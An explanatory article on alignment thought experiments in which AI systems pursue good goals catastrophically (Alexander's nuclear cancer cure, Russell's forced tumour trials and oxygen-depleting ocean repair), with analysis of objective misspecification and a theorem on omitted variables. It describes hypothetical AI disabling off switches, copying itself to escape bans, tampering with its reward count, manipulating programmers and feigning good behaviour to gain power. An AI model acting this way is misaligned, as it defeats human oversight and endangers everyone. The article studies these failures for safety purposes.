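# Curing Cancer and Repairing the Oceans: Examples of AI Pursuing Good Goals by Catastrophic Means

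## The examples and who has used them

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what people want. Writers who introduce the subject often tell short stories about a machine far more capable than any human. Someone gives the machine an admirable task, and it completes the task in a way that maims or kills the people who should have benefited. Nobody in these stories means any harm, and the machine works as built.

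In the killing example, an AI told to end cancer kills everyone who has the disease or could get it. In the tumour-trial example, an AI told to find a cure quickly induces tumours in everyone so that it can test many treatments at once. In the oxygen example, an AI told to reverse ocean acidification does so with a chemical reaction that uses up much of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives a milder example in which a passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as fast as possible. The car takes this literally and reaches 180 miles per hour, and the passenger goes to prison.

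The *objective* is whatever someone builds, trains or tells a system to achieve, whether they write it as a formula or in words. Here it is the shortest journey. An *optimiser* is a system that compares the actions open to it and takes the one that scores best on its objective. This car compares only journey times, so driving at 180 beats driving at 70, however much the passenger would dislike the consequences. *Misspecification* means that the stated objective ranks outcomes differently from the people who stated it. If U scores outcomes by the stated objective and V scores them by what the people care about, then U(x) > U(y) while V(x) < V(y) for some pair of outcomes x and y. A twenty-minute drive that ends in an arrest scores higher on U than a lawful forty-minute drive, and much lower on V.

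A *side effect* is a change that an action causes but that neither satisfies the objective nor helps to achieve it, such as the noise along the road or the passenger's nausea. *Perverse instantiation*, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), means satisfying the wording of a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, as when the car arrives in record time but the passenger can't catch the flight.

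Russell then has the passenger add an instruction to respect the speed limit. The car now accelerates and brakes as hard as it can, swerves through traffic and perhaps pushes other cars aside to gain a few seconds. He grants that enough added instructions would eventually produce something like a skilled human driver in a bit of a hurry. But driving has only local effects, and engineers can find their mistakes in simulators and on test drives. The systems in the cancer and ocean examples have global reach, and Russell argues that no simulator exists for such systems and that people would not get a second attempt.

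### Alexander's cancer stories

The example of curing cancer by killing people appears in the *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who blogs under that name. The FAQ is a layman's introduction loosely adapted from Bostrom's book. Alexander defines a superintelligence as a mind much more intelligent than any human. He uses the cancer example to answer a sceptic who points out that computers only do what people command, and who asks why the machine would ever be hostile if the right people build it first.

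Alexander argues that nobody could guide the machine through every action needed to cure cancer, because anyone who knew all the actions could cure it already. Its makers therefore have to give it a final goal and trust it to find the intermediate steps. It also needs a way to choose between strategies. For example, research on protein folding might be very likely to cure 50 per cent of cancers, while genetic engineering might be moderately likely to cure 90 per cent. Alexander's machine compares strategies only by how much cancer they would eliminate, how soon and with what probability.

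Nuclear war then scores best on every criterion. The machine hacks into a nuclear base, launches all the missiles and kills everyone in the world. This reduces cancer to zero, whereas medicines work only some of the time. It is also faster than inventing and distributing a drug, and Alexander takes it for granted that the missiles would succeed where a drug might not. He calls the plan "relatively easy", which assumes the machine can break into weapons systems. Earlier in the FAQ, he argues that a superintelligence with an internet connection could gain this power by spreading copies of itself through the world's computers until it controlled the ones that target nuclear weapons.

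Curing a patient ordinarily means that the patient survives, but a machine that measures only the amount of cancer gives a dead patient the same score as a cured one.

Alexander argues that a superintelligence could do this even though it would know that people do not want their cancer ended by missiles. Its command was to cure cancer as effectively as possible, and that command includes nothing about what people would like. He compares the machine to people who use contraception. They understand that sexual desire evolved because it led to reproduction, but they use condoms anyway because they feel the desire but don't care about its evolutionary purpose.

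Alexander puts much of the blame on open-ended goals, which call for doing something as much as possible. "Find as many digits of pi as you can within one year" is open-ended, unlike "find the first hundred digits of pi", which has a clear end point. A machine that could compute a trillion digits in the year on its own hardware could instead spend a month seizing a supercomputer two hundred times as fast and still finish with more than 180 trillion. Seizing every computer in the world would yield even more. Curing cancer "as effectively as possible" is open-ended in the same sense, though the parallel is imperfect because there are always more digits of pi to find, whereas the amount of cancer cannot fall below zero.

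Later in the FAQ, Alexander uses the killing example again to warn that tests of a weaker machine can mislead. A machine no cleverer than an ordinary person, told to cure cancer, could do no better than become a doctor or go into pharmaceutical research. Its makers could not tell from this good behaviour whether it had understood them. It might be sincerely absorbed in research and still switch to destroying the world once it became powerful enough, or it might be behaving well in order to gain that power. Alexander then considers several amendments to the instruction, including a ban on killing, and finds problems with each. He would like a machine that shares human morality and wants to cure cancer for the reasons people do.

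He had already used the idea in a 2015 blog post, where he wrote that telling an AI to cure cancer or end world hunger would have much the same result as the order for peace in the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron*. In the film, the robot Ultron calculates that the surest way to peace is to destroy all life. It is unclear who first told the story about cancer. It closely resembles stories about wishes that are granted literally, so several people may have thought of it independently.

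The 2015 post also contains a cancer story with a different mechanism. An AI designed to cure cancer has a module that counts how much cancer it has cured. The AI hacks the module and sets the count to the highest number its memory can represent. This is usually called *reward tampering*, which means changing the measurement of success instead of achieving what it stands for. The AI then acquires more memory so that it can represent higher numbers, first by taking over the world's computing power and then by turning other things into computers, including, as Alexander notes, human civilisation.

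Alexander had two precedents in mind. People with electrodes in certain regions of the brain will press the stimulation button thousands of times an hour and fight anyone who tries to take it away. He also recalled hearing of a program that bred computer code by trial and selection and ended up with code that had hacked the scoring function and set it to an absurdly high number. He could not find the source for that case, so it counts as an anecdote. He concluded that if every system that learns from reward shares this weakness, people can study it now, before anyone knows what advanced AI will look like. The *Superintelligence FAQ* includes the same problem, without the cancer example, in its closing list of open research questions.

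The difference in mechanism matters to what these stories illustrate. The missiles do reduce cancer to zero, while altering the count leaves the disease untouched. A more careful definition of "cure" would not prevent that alteration from succeeding if the AI could still overwrite the number by which it judges its success.

### Russell's cancer cure and ocean repair

The tumour-trial and oxygen examples appear one after the other on one page of Russell's *Human Compatible*, in a chapter on the dangers of overly intelligent machines. The book came out in the United States and Britain in 2019, and Penguin reissued it with an afterword in 2023.

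Russell introduces the examples through older material. By 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener had identified what he saw as a core difficulty, that people cannot define their true purposes correctly and completely. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and starved because his food did too. He adds Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broom to fetch water without saying how much. Russell had been using the Midas comparison for some time before the book. When he was setting up a research centre at Berkeley to work on the problem, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an article based on the same comparison. The article quotes a warning about "an optimization process more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives".

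In the book, the cancer story follows Russell's complaint that social media algorithms have wrought havoc on society by maximising advertising revenue. Because a reader might blame the ignoble goal, Russell next gives an example with a noble one. Someone asks a future superintelligent system to find a cure for cancer, "ideally as quickly as possible", because a person dies of cancer every 3.5 seconds (about nine million people a year). Within hours the system has read the entire biomedical literature and hypothesised millions of untested compounds that might work. Within weeks it has induced multiple tumours of different kinds in every living human being to run medical trials of the compounds, because, Russell writes, this is the fastest way to find a cure.

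He does not say how many people survive or whether the cure ever arrives. The request for speed explains much of what happens, since a system with decades to work could study only the patients who already have tumours. The request is also humane, because the person making it is thinking of the people who will die while the research goes on.

Russell also gives an environmental example. Rising carbon dioxide levels are making seawater more acidic, and someone asks the machine to counter this. The machine develops a new catalyst, a substance that speeds up a chemical reaction, which enables an extremely fast reaction between ocean and atmosphere. The reaction restores the oceans' former pH, the usual measure of acidity, but it also uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and humanity asphyxiates "slowly and painfully". No one asks the machine to act quickly. Russell uses the word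 "rapid" twice, once for the acidification and once for the reaction. He does not identify the catalyst or specify the reaction.

In Russell's later version of the ocean story, a climate conference makes the request and stipulates that the by-products must be non-toxic and that no fish may be harmed. This answers a possible objection to the 2019 version, that any sensible person would have attached some conditions. The delegates' conditions cover the dangers they have thought of, poison and dead fish, but not a shortage of oxygen in the air.

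Russell calls the two 2019 scenarios "unsubtle". He thinks people are more likely to give powerful machines the goal of increasing profit, engagement or scores on happiness surveys, and that the damage could come slowly. For example, a machine told to reduce energy consumption might persuade people to have fewer children. In all these cases, he sees an objective that leaves out something people care about.

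Russell returns to cancer a few pages later, in an argument about off switches. A machine that has the objective of fetching coffee will fail if someone turns it off on the way, so it has a reason to disable its switch, and he notes that the same is true of a machine whose objective is to cure cancer. Alexander makes the equivalent argument about the machine that calculates pi. The argument matters to both stories because otherwise someone could turn the machine off when the first missiles or tumours appeared.

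### The standard model

Russell uses his examples to criticise a way of building machines that he calls the *standard model*, in which people define a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. The model rests on a definition of intelligence that he traces to the beginnings of AI, under which a machine is more intelligent the better its choices can be expected to serve its goals.

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, describes how the model works in practice. A problem-solving program receives a cost function and a test for whether it has reached the goal, and it searches for the cheapest sequence of actions that gets there. A reinforcement learning system, which learns from numerical rewards, receives a reward function and a discount factor, usually written γ. It learns a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that maximises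 the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t. When γ is below 1, a reward counts for less the later it comes. That bears on the cancer stories. A system of this type would score an early cure above a late one even if its instructions contained no word about speed, so the haste does not have to come from a careless request. Other disciplines follow the same scheme, as Russell points out: control theorists minimise cost functions, and economists maximise the utility of individuals or the welfare of groups.

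*If We Succeed* makes the general argument without the cancer or ocean examples. Russell claims that catastrophe requires only a highly competent machine and humans who cannot specify their preferences completely and correctly. The dangerous objectives come from people, so the machine need not become conscious or develop its own purposes. He recalls the old joke that the third wish to a genie is always to undo the first two.

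From this he concludes that the standard model makes a future in which machines take control "almost inevitable". That claim is much stronger than the stories alone can support, since they can show only that a stated goal and a terrible outcome are compatible. Russell's conclusion also requires that people will hardly ever state an objective completely once a system leaves artificial settings such as a simulated Go board, and that a capable machine will exploit any omission. His remedy is to build machines that remain uncertain about what people want.

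In a shorter paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell traces the original error to defining intelligence in machines as we do in humans, as success in pursuing one's own objectives. He argues that this definition makes sense for humans because they are entitled to their own objectives, but that machines are not, and people should want them to pursue human objectives instead. The paper's main example of "misspecified objectives" is recommendation algorithms that maximise clicks, which are already in use. According to Russell, they learn to make users more predictable instead of simply suiting their tastes, and he suggests that this may contribute to polarisation and extremism.

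A footnote to the same paper includes a comparison by the computer scientist Danny Hillis between uncontrollable AI systems and fossil-fuel corporations that maximise profit at the expense of humanity's future. The comparison fits Alexander's reply to his sceptic rather well. The managers of an oil company know that people outside it want a stable climate, but they have little reason to act on that knowledge if the company rewards them only for profit.

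## Misspecified goal, missing constraint, or neither

Writers who retell these stories tend to explain them all the same way. Tanit Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, presents the tumour-trial example as a result of people's inability to specify objectives perfectly, and Russell treats both of his examples in *Human Compatible* similarly. This explanation is correct, because in each story the machine ranks outcomes differently from the people who gave it the task. But it covers so many kinds of mistake that it gives little idea of what those people should have said instead, which depends on the part the harm plays in the machine's plan.

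### The part the harm plays

The doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence, distinguishes harm that someone uses as a means from harm that someone only foresees. In the standard illustration, one pilot bombs a munitions factory knowing that the explosion will kill people nearby, while another bombs houses to terrify the enemy into surrender. Suppose everyone had left town the night before. The first pilot would still have destroyed the factory, but the second would have frightened far fewer people, because his plan depended on killing residents.

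We can ask the same question about a machine without assuming it has intentions in the human sense. We only need to imagine the plan without the harm and check whether it still achieves the objective.

In the killing example, Alexander's machine scores a dead patient the same as a cured one, so killing people directly satisfies its objective. If everyone somehow survived the missiles, there would be as much cancer as before, and probably more, since radiation causes it.

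In the tumour-trial example, Russell's machine has to find a cure, and inducing a tumour does not itself achieve that goal. The machine induces tumours because its trials need patients, so this is *harm as a means*. Any deaths are a side effect, because the trials would go just as well if every subject survived. Philosophers argue over similar cases, since the pilot who bombed the houses could say that he only needed people to seem dead until the war ended. But giving healthy people cancer is a serious injury whether or not they die of it.

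Neither of the two cancer instructions would lead to the other's catastrophe, because killing everyone does not find a cure, and giving everyone tumours increases the amount of cancer, at least at first.

In the oxygen example, nobody needs to suffocate for the sea to recover. If every person had a private supply of air, the reaction would restore the pH just as well. Even if the plan has to use up oxygen because it is an ingredient in Russell's unspecified reaction, the suffocation is still a side effect. The doctrine of double effect would not excuse it, because the doctrine also requires the good to be in proportion to the harm, and a healthy ocean is not worth human extinction.

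A rule against side effects therefore addresses only the oxygen example directly. A machine that had to end cancer with as few side effects as possible might replace the missiles with a poison that kills people but spares buildings and forests. In the tumour trials, it might choose tumours that cause no pain. A wider rule against all change would cover the deaths and the tumours, but it would also cover the good that a cure does, since an effective cure changes millions of bodies. Someone would therefore have to tell the machine which changes are part of the task.

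### The smallest repair

Another way to compare the examples is to find the smallest change to each instruction that would rule out the catastrophe. "Smallest" has no exact measure here, but the kind of change needed is a clue to what was wrong with the instruction.

For the killing example, the obvious candidate is to ask for people to be "cancer-free and alive". The wording needs some care. "Everyone who is alive is free of cancer" is true of an empty world, because there is nobody in it to serve as a counterexample. The instruction has to refer to the people who exist when someone gives it:

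- For every person x: if x is alive at the end, x has no cancer. (Killing everyone satisfies this.)
- For every person x alive at the start: x is alive at the end and has no cancer. (Killing anyone violates this.)

The stronger wording rules out the missiles. It also restores the ordinary meaning of "cure", so the repair corrects the description of the goal. But it permits a machine to keep everybody sedated, or to sterilise them so that no future person can develop the disease. It even permits the tumour trials, provided that everyone recovers by the end. It also sets no date for that end, which makes the instruction impossible to satisfy because people die of other things.

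"No experiment without consent" is a natural repair for the tumour-trial example. It rightly leaves the goal alone, because people object to the method, and forced trials could still produce a good cure. But the machine could obtain consent by lying or by offering money to people who are desperate for it. It could also contaminate the water supply with something that causes cancer and then offer its compounds to the patients, who would have every reason to consent. This would comply with the rule, because the contamination is not an experiment and every trial subject has consented. The rule also leaves open what would count as a cure, which in real trials depends on the endpoint the researchers choose.

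Deleting the request for speed instead would weaken the case for forced trials but not rule them out. An AI that discounts future rewards would still have a reason to hurry, and even without discounting, testing more compounds on more people might raise the chance of finding a cure at all.

For the oxygen example, one might add "leave the atmosphere as it is". This protects the air but permits any amount of damage on land or in the sea. Taken literally, it is also too strict. It forbids removing carbon dioxide from the air, which is an obvious way to help because the sea absorbs that gas. A machine might even interfere with volcanoes or power stations, since they change the atmosphere too. "Keep oxygen at its present level" is a better repair because it names the variable that the original instruction omitted. It works only if someone thinks of oxygen beforehand, and the delegates in Russell's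 later version of the story thought of poison and fish but not of oxygen.

The killing example thus needs a better definition of success, the tumour-trial example needs a rule about how the machine may pursue success, and the oxygen example needs protection for something with no obvious connection to the task.

### Alexander's repairs and the nearest unblocked strategy

Alexander tries a longer series of repairs to the killing example in the *Superintelligence FAQ*. He begins with "Cure cancer – but make sure not to kill anybody". The machine now has two strategies. It can follow the rule and discover medicines, with a 50 per cent chance of curing cancer within five years. Or it can reprogram itself to remove the rule and launch the missiles, which scores better because it has a 100 per cent chance of ending cancer today. If its makers forbid it to reprogram itself, it can install a copy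 of itself without the rule on another supercomputer, and the copy can launch the missiles.

Both of these escapes assume that the ban is an external restriction on a machine whose objective still favours killing. If the makers instead built the ban into the objective, deaths would lower the score. The machine would then use its current objective to evaluate a future in which it had deleted the ban, and the deaths would still count against that future. Alexander argues elsewhere in the FAQ that a machine with a goal has reason to preserve that goal, which here would include the part that forbids killing.

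His next loophole is harder to close. A machine forbidden to kill anybody might release a deadly virus, on the grounds that the virus does the killing. Alexander remarks that no human judge would acquit a murderer who argued this, but judges apply the law with common sense. The instruction "cure cancer without causing any humans to die" would rule out the virus. But if a cure saves a million people, one of them will probably go on to murder someone. The cure would then have caused a death, so the instruction would forbid the cure too.

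Courts generally hold that a murderer's free choice breaks the chain of causation, so a doctor who once saved the murderer's life isn't responsible for the killing. A machine with that exception in its rules could save lives without being responsible for what the survivors do, but it could also pay people to release the virus, since they would be choosing freely to do it. The law has separate rules on incitement and complicity for people who hire killers, and a designer would have to add those too.

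Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article from an online encyclopaedia that covers AI alignment, describes the general pattern. Let Uᵢ be the machine's objective on round i, and let Xᵢ be the plan that scores best on it. People find Xᵢ unacceptable, so they add a penalty Pᵢ, a negative number that applies to plans of that kind:

Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ + Pᵢ

The new best plan may be harmless, so the problem may seem solved until the machine becomes more capable and finds more options. The best plan then becomes Xᵢ₊₁, which is much like Xᵢ but just different enough to avoid the penalty.

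The article illustrates this with a machine that must make people happy and plans to give them heroin. Its programmers subtract 100 points for that, so the machine moves on to cocaine. They penalise every known drug, and it looks for a new one. When they ban it from forcing any drug on people, it plans to pay humans to do so, and later to run advertisements that persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. Once the programmers penalise this too, the machine returns to telling jokes and taking out the rubbish. It then becomes too capable for anyone to edit against its will and discovers that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

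The killing example can follow the same course. Alexander's figures, treated as scores, give missiles 1 and medicines 0.5. Suppose a virus scores 0.95 and paying people to spread one scores 0.9. Subtracting 1 from every plan in which the machine itself kills people with weapons lowers the missiles to 0 and makes the virus the best plan. Widening the penalty to cover the virus lowers its score to −0.05, and paying people to spread one becomes the best plan. The machine develops medicines only once the penalties cover every lethal plan that scores above 0.5, but its makers can test the penalties only against plans they have thought of.

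According to Arbital, the pattern requires a machine that chooses plans for their consequences, or by some other search that tends to find close substitutes for a blocked plan. The setting must also be too complicated for people to list all the substitutes. In noughts and crosses, people could check every square, so a machine penalised for playing in the centre could not find an unforeseen square that works almost as well. Finally, the makers must lack an exact statement of what they value. A chess program doesn't need endless repairs because the rules define checkmate exactly. A pathologist can define "free of cancer" fairly well, but nobody has a comparable definition of an acceptable way to achieve that.

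A commenter on the article, addressed as Paul, agrees that such repairs look doomed. He doubts that sensible people will build a machine that maximises an explicit goal subject to a list of exceptions, so he sees the problem as a reason to reject that design. The reply is that other designs may also turn out to search for the best plan, including ones that choose actions by whether people would approve of them. So Alexander's sequence is a good argument against repairing an unrestrained optimiser one exception at a time, but it doesn't show that every machine that works on cancer will be one.

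Arbital recommends listing permitted strategies instead of forbidden ones. A machine limited to laboratory research and registered trials with volunteers could not use the missiles or the forced tumours, but it also could not use any good method its makers had not thought of. Finding such methods is much of the reason for asking a superintelligence.

Alexander's next fix replaces the list of rules with an instruction to cure cancer in the way the programmer wants. But the machine in his story is very good at manipulation, so it could persuade the programmer to want a nuclear war and then start one. He compares this to a flaw that critics found in Jeremy Bentham's theory that morality means maximising pleasure. The theory seems to recommend kidnapping people and stimulating their brains electrically.

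The makers can try to prevent manipulation by basing the goal on what people want now, before the machine has influenced them. Alexander's verdict is "Maybe". He worries that the proposal contains a flaw too subtle for people to notice and that nobody knows how to write it as code. Even if it worked, it would give enormous power to the people whose wishes the machine followed.

### Whether a missing constraint is only misspecification

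One might argue that the tumour-trial and oxygen examples are misspecified goals after all, because a designer can write any constraint into the objective. If U is the original objective, the designer can define a new one:

U′(x) = U(x) if x satisfies the constraint, and U′(x) = −∞ otherwise

A machine that maximises U′ will never choose an outcome that breaks the constraint if it can be sure of one that respects it. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a forum post about the same problem, likewise treats adding a constraint and modifying the reward as similar repairs. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) also classifies side effects as a case of the wrong objective. It argues that a designer who writes an objective about one aspect of a large environment implicitly expresses indifference to the rest. Under certain assumptions, optimising such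 an incomplete objective provably leaves people worse off eventually.

The argument is mathematically sound under some conditions. One is that the objective must be able to score entire histories, not only final states. Two worlds might end with the same cure and the same healthy people, even though the trial subjects consented in only one of them. An objective that scores only the final state would give both worlds the same score.

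The infinite penalty is also a problem when outcomes are uncertain. Every drug trial has some chance of killing a patient. If a death scores −∞, any plan with even a tiny chance of a death has an expected score of −∞. An ordinary trial therefore scores no better than a nuclear war, so the score gives the machine no reason to prefer the trial. This is the mathematical version of Alexander's point that a ban on causing deaths may forbid the cure.

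A finite penalty avoids this, but a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Suppose the forced trials kill 50 million people and produce a cure ten years early. Russell's figure implies nine million cancer deaths a year, so the early cure could save up to 90 million people. A machine that counts every death equally would go ahead with the trials. Most people would still object, which suggests that they want a rule that holds even when breaking it would save more lives, rather than just a larger penalty for deaths.

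The philosopher Robert Nozick made a similar distinction in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Someone trying to minimise the total number of rights violations may violate one person's rights to prevent several other violations, but someone who treats rights as constraints on their own conduct may not. A designer can express the constraint in an objective by penalising only the machine's own violations. But the designer then has to define which violations are the machine's own, and the virus and the hired killers become loopholes again.

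In the broad sense, misspecification includes missing constraints, so the disagreement is partly about words. Amodei and colleagues give a practical reason to treat missing constraints separately. Different tasks can have similar side effects, so designers need not list them anew for each task. A robot that paints walls, a robot that cleans offices and a factory controller should all avoid knocking over furniture. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggest training a system on many tasks and keeping what it learns about side effects separate from what it learns about any particular goal. They write that a successful approach "might be transferable across tasks", which would give designers a general defence against one common mistake in writing objectives.

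*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning systems, calls for a similar general heuristic. In one environment, the stated reward is only for reaching a goal, but a separate performance score subtracts 5 points if the agent leaves a box against a wall and 10 if it leaves the box in a corner. The larger deduction applies because the box is stuck, whatever it contains.

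This approach suits the oxygen example best. People need to breathe whether a machine is repairing the ocean, curing cancer or making steel, so a constraint that protects the air in one task would protect it in the others. A ban on giving people diseases would transfer just as well, but the definition of "cure" is specific to medicine and couldn't be learned from experience with cleaning robots.

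*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argues that to avoid side effects, an agent must understand the value of everything in its environment relative to its objective, including things that don't affect its reward. If so, the general defence requires much of the knowledge about human values that it was supposed to make unnecessary. This matters for the ocean task because a machine can't restore the pH of every ocean without changing the planet, whereas a cleaning robot can finish its work and leave the room almost as it was. A limit on change strict enough to save the oxygen might also prevent the repair, unless the machine knows which changes people would welcome.

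*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) suggests building agents that prefer easily reversible actions. This requires less of the machine than knowing the value of everything, and it strongly discourages killing people or using up the oxygen. It gives less protection against the tumour trials, because a machine that expects to find a cure may also expect to reverse the tumours.

### When the instruction is not at fault

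All these repairs assume that the machine pursues the goal its makers gave it and correctly predicts what its plan will do. The same catastrophes could happen for other reasons.

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when developers specify the right goal but the system learns a different one that fitted its training equally well. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the far right of a video game level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles competently but often ran past the coin to the right-hand end, because it had learned to go right.

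Suppose developers reward a medical system for every patient who ends up alive and free of cancer. If patients whose tumours disappear nearly always survive, a system that learns only to eliminate tumours will earn almost the same rewards as one that learns to save patients. The difference appears when the system gains access to missiles, which would eliminate both the tumours and the patients. A system that learned only to eliminate tumours would still launch them, even though the repaired instruction rewards it only for living patients. More training on treatments that destroy the tumour but kill the patient might prevent this, but rewording the reward would not. This case differs from Alexander's version because killing everyone scores very badly under the reward the developers wrote, whereas it scores very well under his command.

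Reward tampering fits different stories, such as Alexander's machine that overwrites its count of cured cancers. Similarly, a trial system could record a useless compound as effective, and an ocean system could alter the instruments that measure pH. The disease or the acidity would then stay as it was, unlike in the three examples as originally told. Amodei and colleagues also count some reward tampering as a wrong objective, as when a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess disables its own vision.

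A false belief about the consequences can also lead to catastrophe. Amodei and colleagues have a separate category for systems that have the correct objective and would behave well if their beliefs were perfect, but that learned from too little data or bad data. The oxygen example fits this category if the machine's objective includes breathable air but it wrongly calculates that the reaction will stop after using a trace of the oxygen, when the reaction actually uses a quarter. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* gives the human parallel of the scientists and engineers who modernised the world and hastened climate change, although neither they nor the societies that supported them wanted it.

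In the oxygen example, a machine with a false belief about the reaction would abandon its plan if shown an accurate forecast, while a machine that gave oxygen no value would continue. Russell means the latter, but the events of his story fit both. False belief explains less of the tumour-trial example. A machine might wrongly expect to cure everybody before anyone died, but that would not explain why it didn't ask them first. False belief could explain the killing example only if the machine believed that people survive nuclear missiles.

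The last diagnosis is that the machines have too much power. Without needing permission, the machine in the killing example can launch missiles, and the others can reach every human body or start a reaction across all the oceans. If they could only propose plans, somebody would read the proposal to launch the missiles and refuse it. Amodei and colleagues note that systems that only make recommendations can usually do limited harm, whereas a system with direct control can do damage that people may be unable to correct.

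Approval is a weaker safeguard when people cannot see the danger in a plan. Alexander imagines a superintelligence in a sealed cave with no internet connection. Its keepers ask for a cancer cure, receive a chemical, and must decide whether to inject it into millions of people. They still have formal control, but they may not understand the chemical well enough to use it wisely. Approval has the same weakness in the oxygen example, because a committee might well approve a catalyst that restores the sea even if it would never approve forced tumours.

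A machine's power also matters under the other diagnoses, because a machine with the wrong goal or a false belief does much less damage if it has to ask before acting. Russell would like machines to have an incentive to ask. In his assistance games, a machine must serve a person's preferences without knowing what they are. As a result, it has no incentive to prevent people from switching it off and may have an incentive to let them. It also tends to avoid changing things whose value it does not know. In the oxygen example, it would consult people before starting the reaction, even if the request had not mentioned oxygen.

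The table shows which versions of each example fit each diagnosis. Here, "misspecified" means only that the goal describes success wrongly, since the broader sense would also include every missing constraint. Each diagnosis can apply even if the machine understood the request correctly.

| Diagnosis | Killing example | Tumour-trial example | Oxygen example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecified goal | Fits as told: a dead patient scores as a success | Poor fit: the cure could be genuine | Poor fit: the sea really recovers |
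| Missing constraint | Partial fit: a ban on killing leaves an objective that still favours lethal plans | Fits as told: no rule requires consent | Fits as told: nothing protects the oxygen |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Fits if the developers rewarded survival but the system learned only to eliminate tumours | Fits if they rewarded voluntary trials but the system learned only to run more trials | Fits if they rewarded healthy seas and air but the system learned only to restore pH |
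| Reward tampering | Fits only if the system changes the count of cases | Fits only if the system falsifies the trial results | Fits only if the system alters the pH readings |
| False belief | Very poor fit: the system would have to expect people to survive | Could explain deaths, but not the lack of consent | Fits if the system expected to use very little oxygen |
| Power without approval | Fits as told: a reviewer would refuse the plan | Fits as told: a reviewer would refuse the plan | Fits as told, but a reviewer might miss the danger |

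## What can be proved about incomplete objectives

The request in the oxygen example does not protect the air, but that alone does not explain why the machine uses up so much of it, since a machine that gave oxygen no value might just as well leave it alone. Russell (2014) gives a general reason to expect worse in *Of myths and moonshine*. He writes that a system optimising a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". People may strongly dislike the result if they care about one of those variables. An *omitted variable* is something people care about that the stated objective does not mention, such as oxygen in Russell's ocean story.

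Edge.org, a website for debate among scientists, published the comment in a discussion of Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI*. Comments there were limited to 500 words, and Russell did not try to prove the claim. He repeats it in slides on the Future of Life Institute's website, which include "Cure cancer" as a sample goal. Survey researchers have since asked AI specialists what they think of the claim.

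A hypothetical client asks a builder for as much floor space as possible on a small plot and forgets to mention the garden. The builder covers the whole plot, because each square metre of garden could become a square metre of floor. He has nothing against gardens, but he has no reason to leave any of this one. He also has no reason to change the colour of the front door, because no colour would add floor space. Russell needs the word "often" because his claim applies only to variables that the machine can use up to get more of what it is told to maximise.

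*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, raises a doubt about the claim, which is probably true when a machine pushes the variables it counts to values that would never arise naturally, but is less obvious when they only have to reach plausible values. The oxygen example is close to the second case, because Russell's machine only has to restore a pH that the oceans had before. If the oxygen reaches an extreme, the cause must therefore be the machine's method rather than its target.

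### A theorem about omitted variables

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns the claim into a theorem. Its model describes the world by L attributes, each of which people would like more of. A function U gives the value of a state s to people. A second function C, which also rises with every attribute, represents limited resources, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. People give a robot an objective that depends on only J of the L attributes, where J < L. The robot gradually changes the world until this objective is as high as it can go, or keeps raising it forever if it has no upper limit. Nobody knows which route the robot will take, so the results have to hold for every route.

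If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective must be at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to improve an attribute that the objective includes. This would raise its score, so the state would not have been final.

As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out, this need not be bad, because people might find the lowest level tolerable. Their main theorem identifies the conditions under which it is bad. For any level of value u, the set of states that are both possible and worth at least u to people must be *compact*, which here means roughly that going too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. Optimisation then eventually pushes the value below u, whichever attributes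 people mentioned. Because the theorem holds for every u, the loss is limited only by how far the omitted attributes can fall.

The proof uses the same kind of trade. Among the states worth at least u, one scores highest on the robot's objective, so any state that scores higher must be worth less than u. The robot can reach a higher score by giving up slightly more of an omitted attribute, so if it keeps optimising, it ends up below u. The compactness condition is also necessary. Where it fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct an incomplete objective and a route along which the value keeps returning to u or better.

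Diminishing returns are enough to meet the condition, along with some technical assumptions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the value of a little more of it divided by the resources it takes up:

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

If the value of a further gain in an attribute falls towards zero as the attribute grows, each gain is worth less relative to what people give up for it. The robot keeps increasing the attribute anyway, because its objective leaves out those losses.

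One example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four quantities cannot add up to more than 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to raise revenue and engagement. The total value rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it started. The same happens with any other pair of attributes.

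### A worked ocean case

A smaller case with invented numbers shows the same pattern. Let x be the share of the ocean's lost pH that a machine restores, and y the share of the atmosphere's oxygen that remains. The machine can reach any combination where x² + y² ≤ 1 and neither x nor y is negative. People value the outcome at x + 3y, but they tell the machine only to make x as large as possible. If the machine wastes nothing, y = √(1 − x²).

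| pH restored (x), the machine's score | Oxygen kept (y) | True value (x + 3y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 3.08 |
| 0.32 | 0.95 | 3.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 2.21 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

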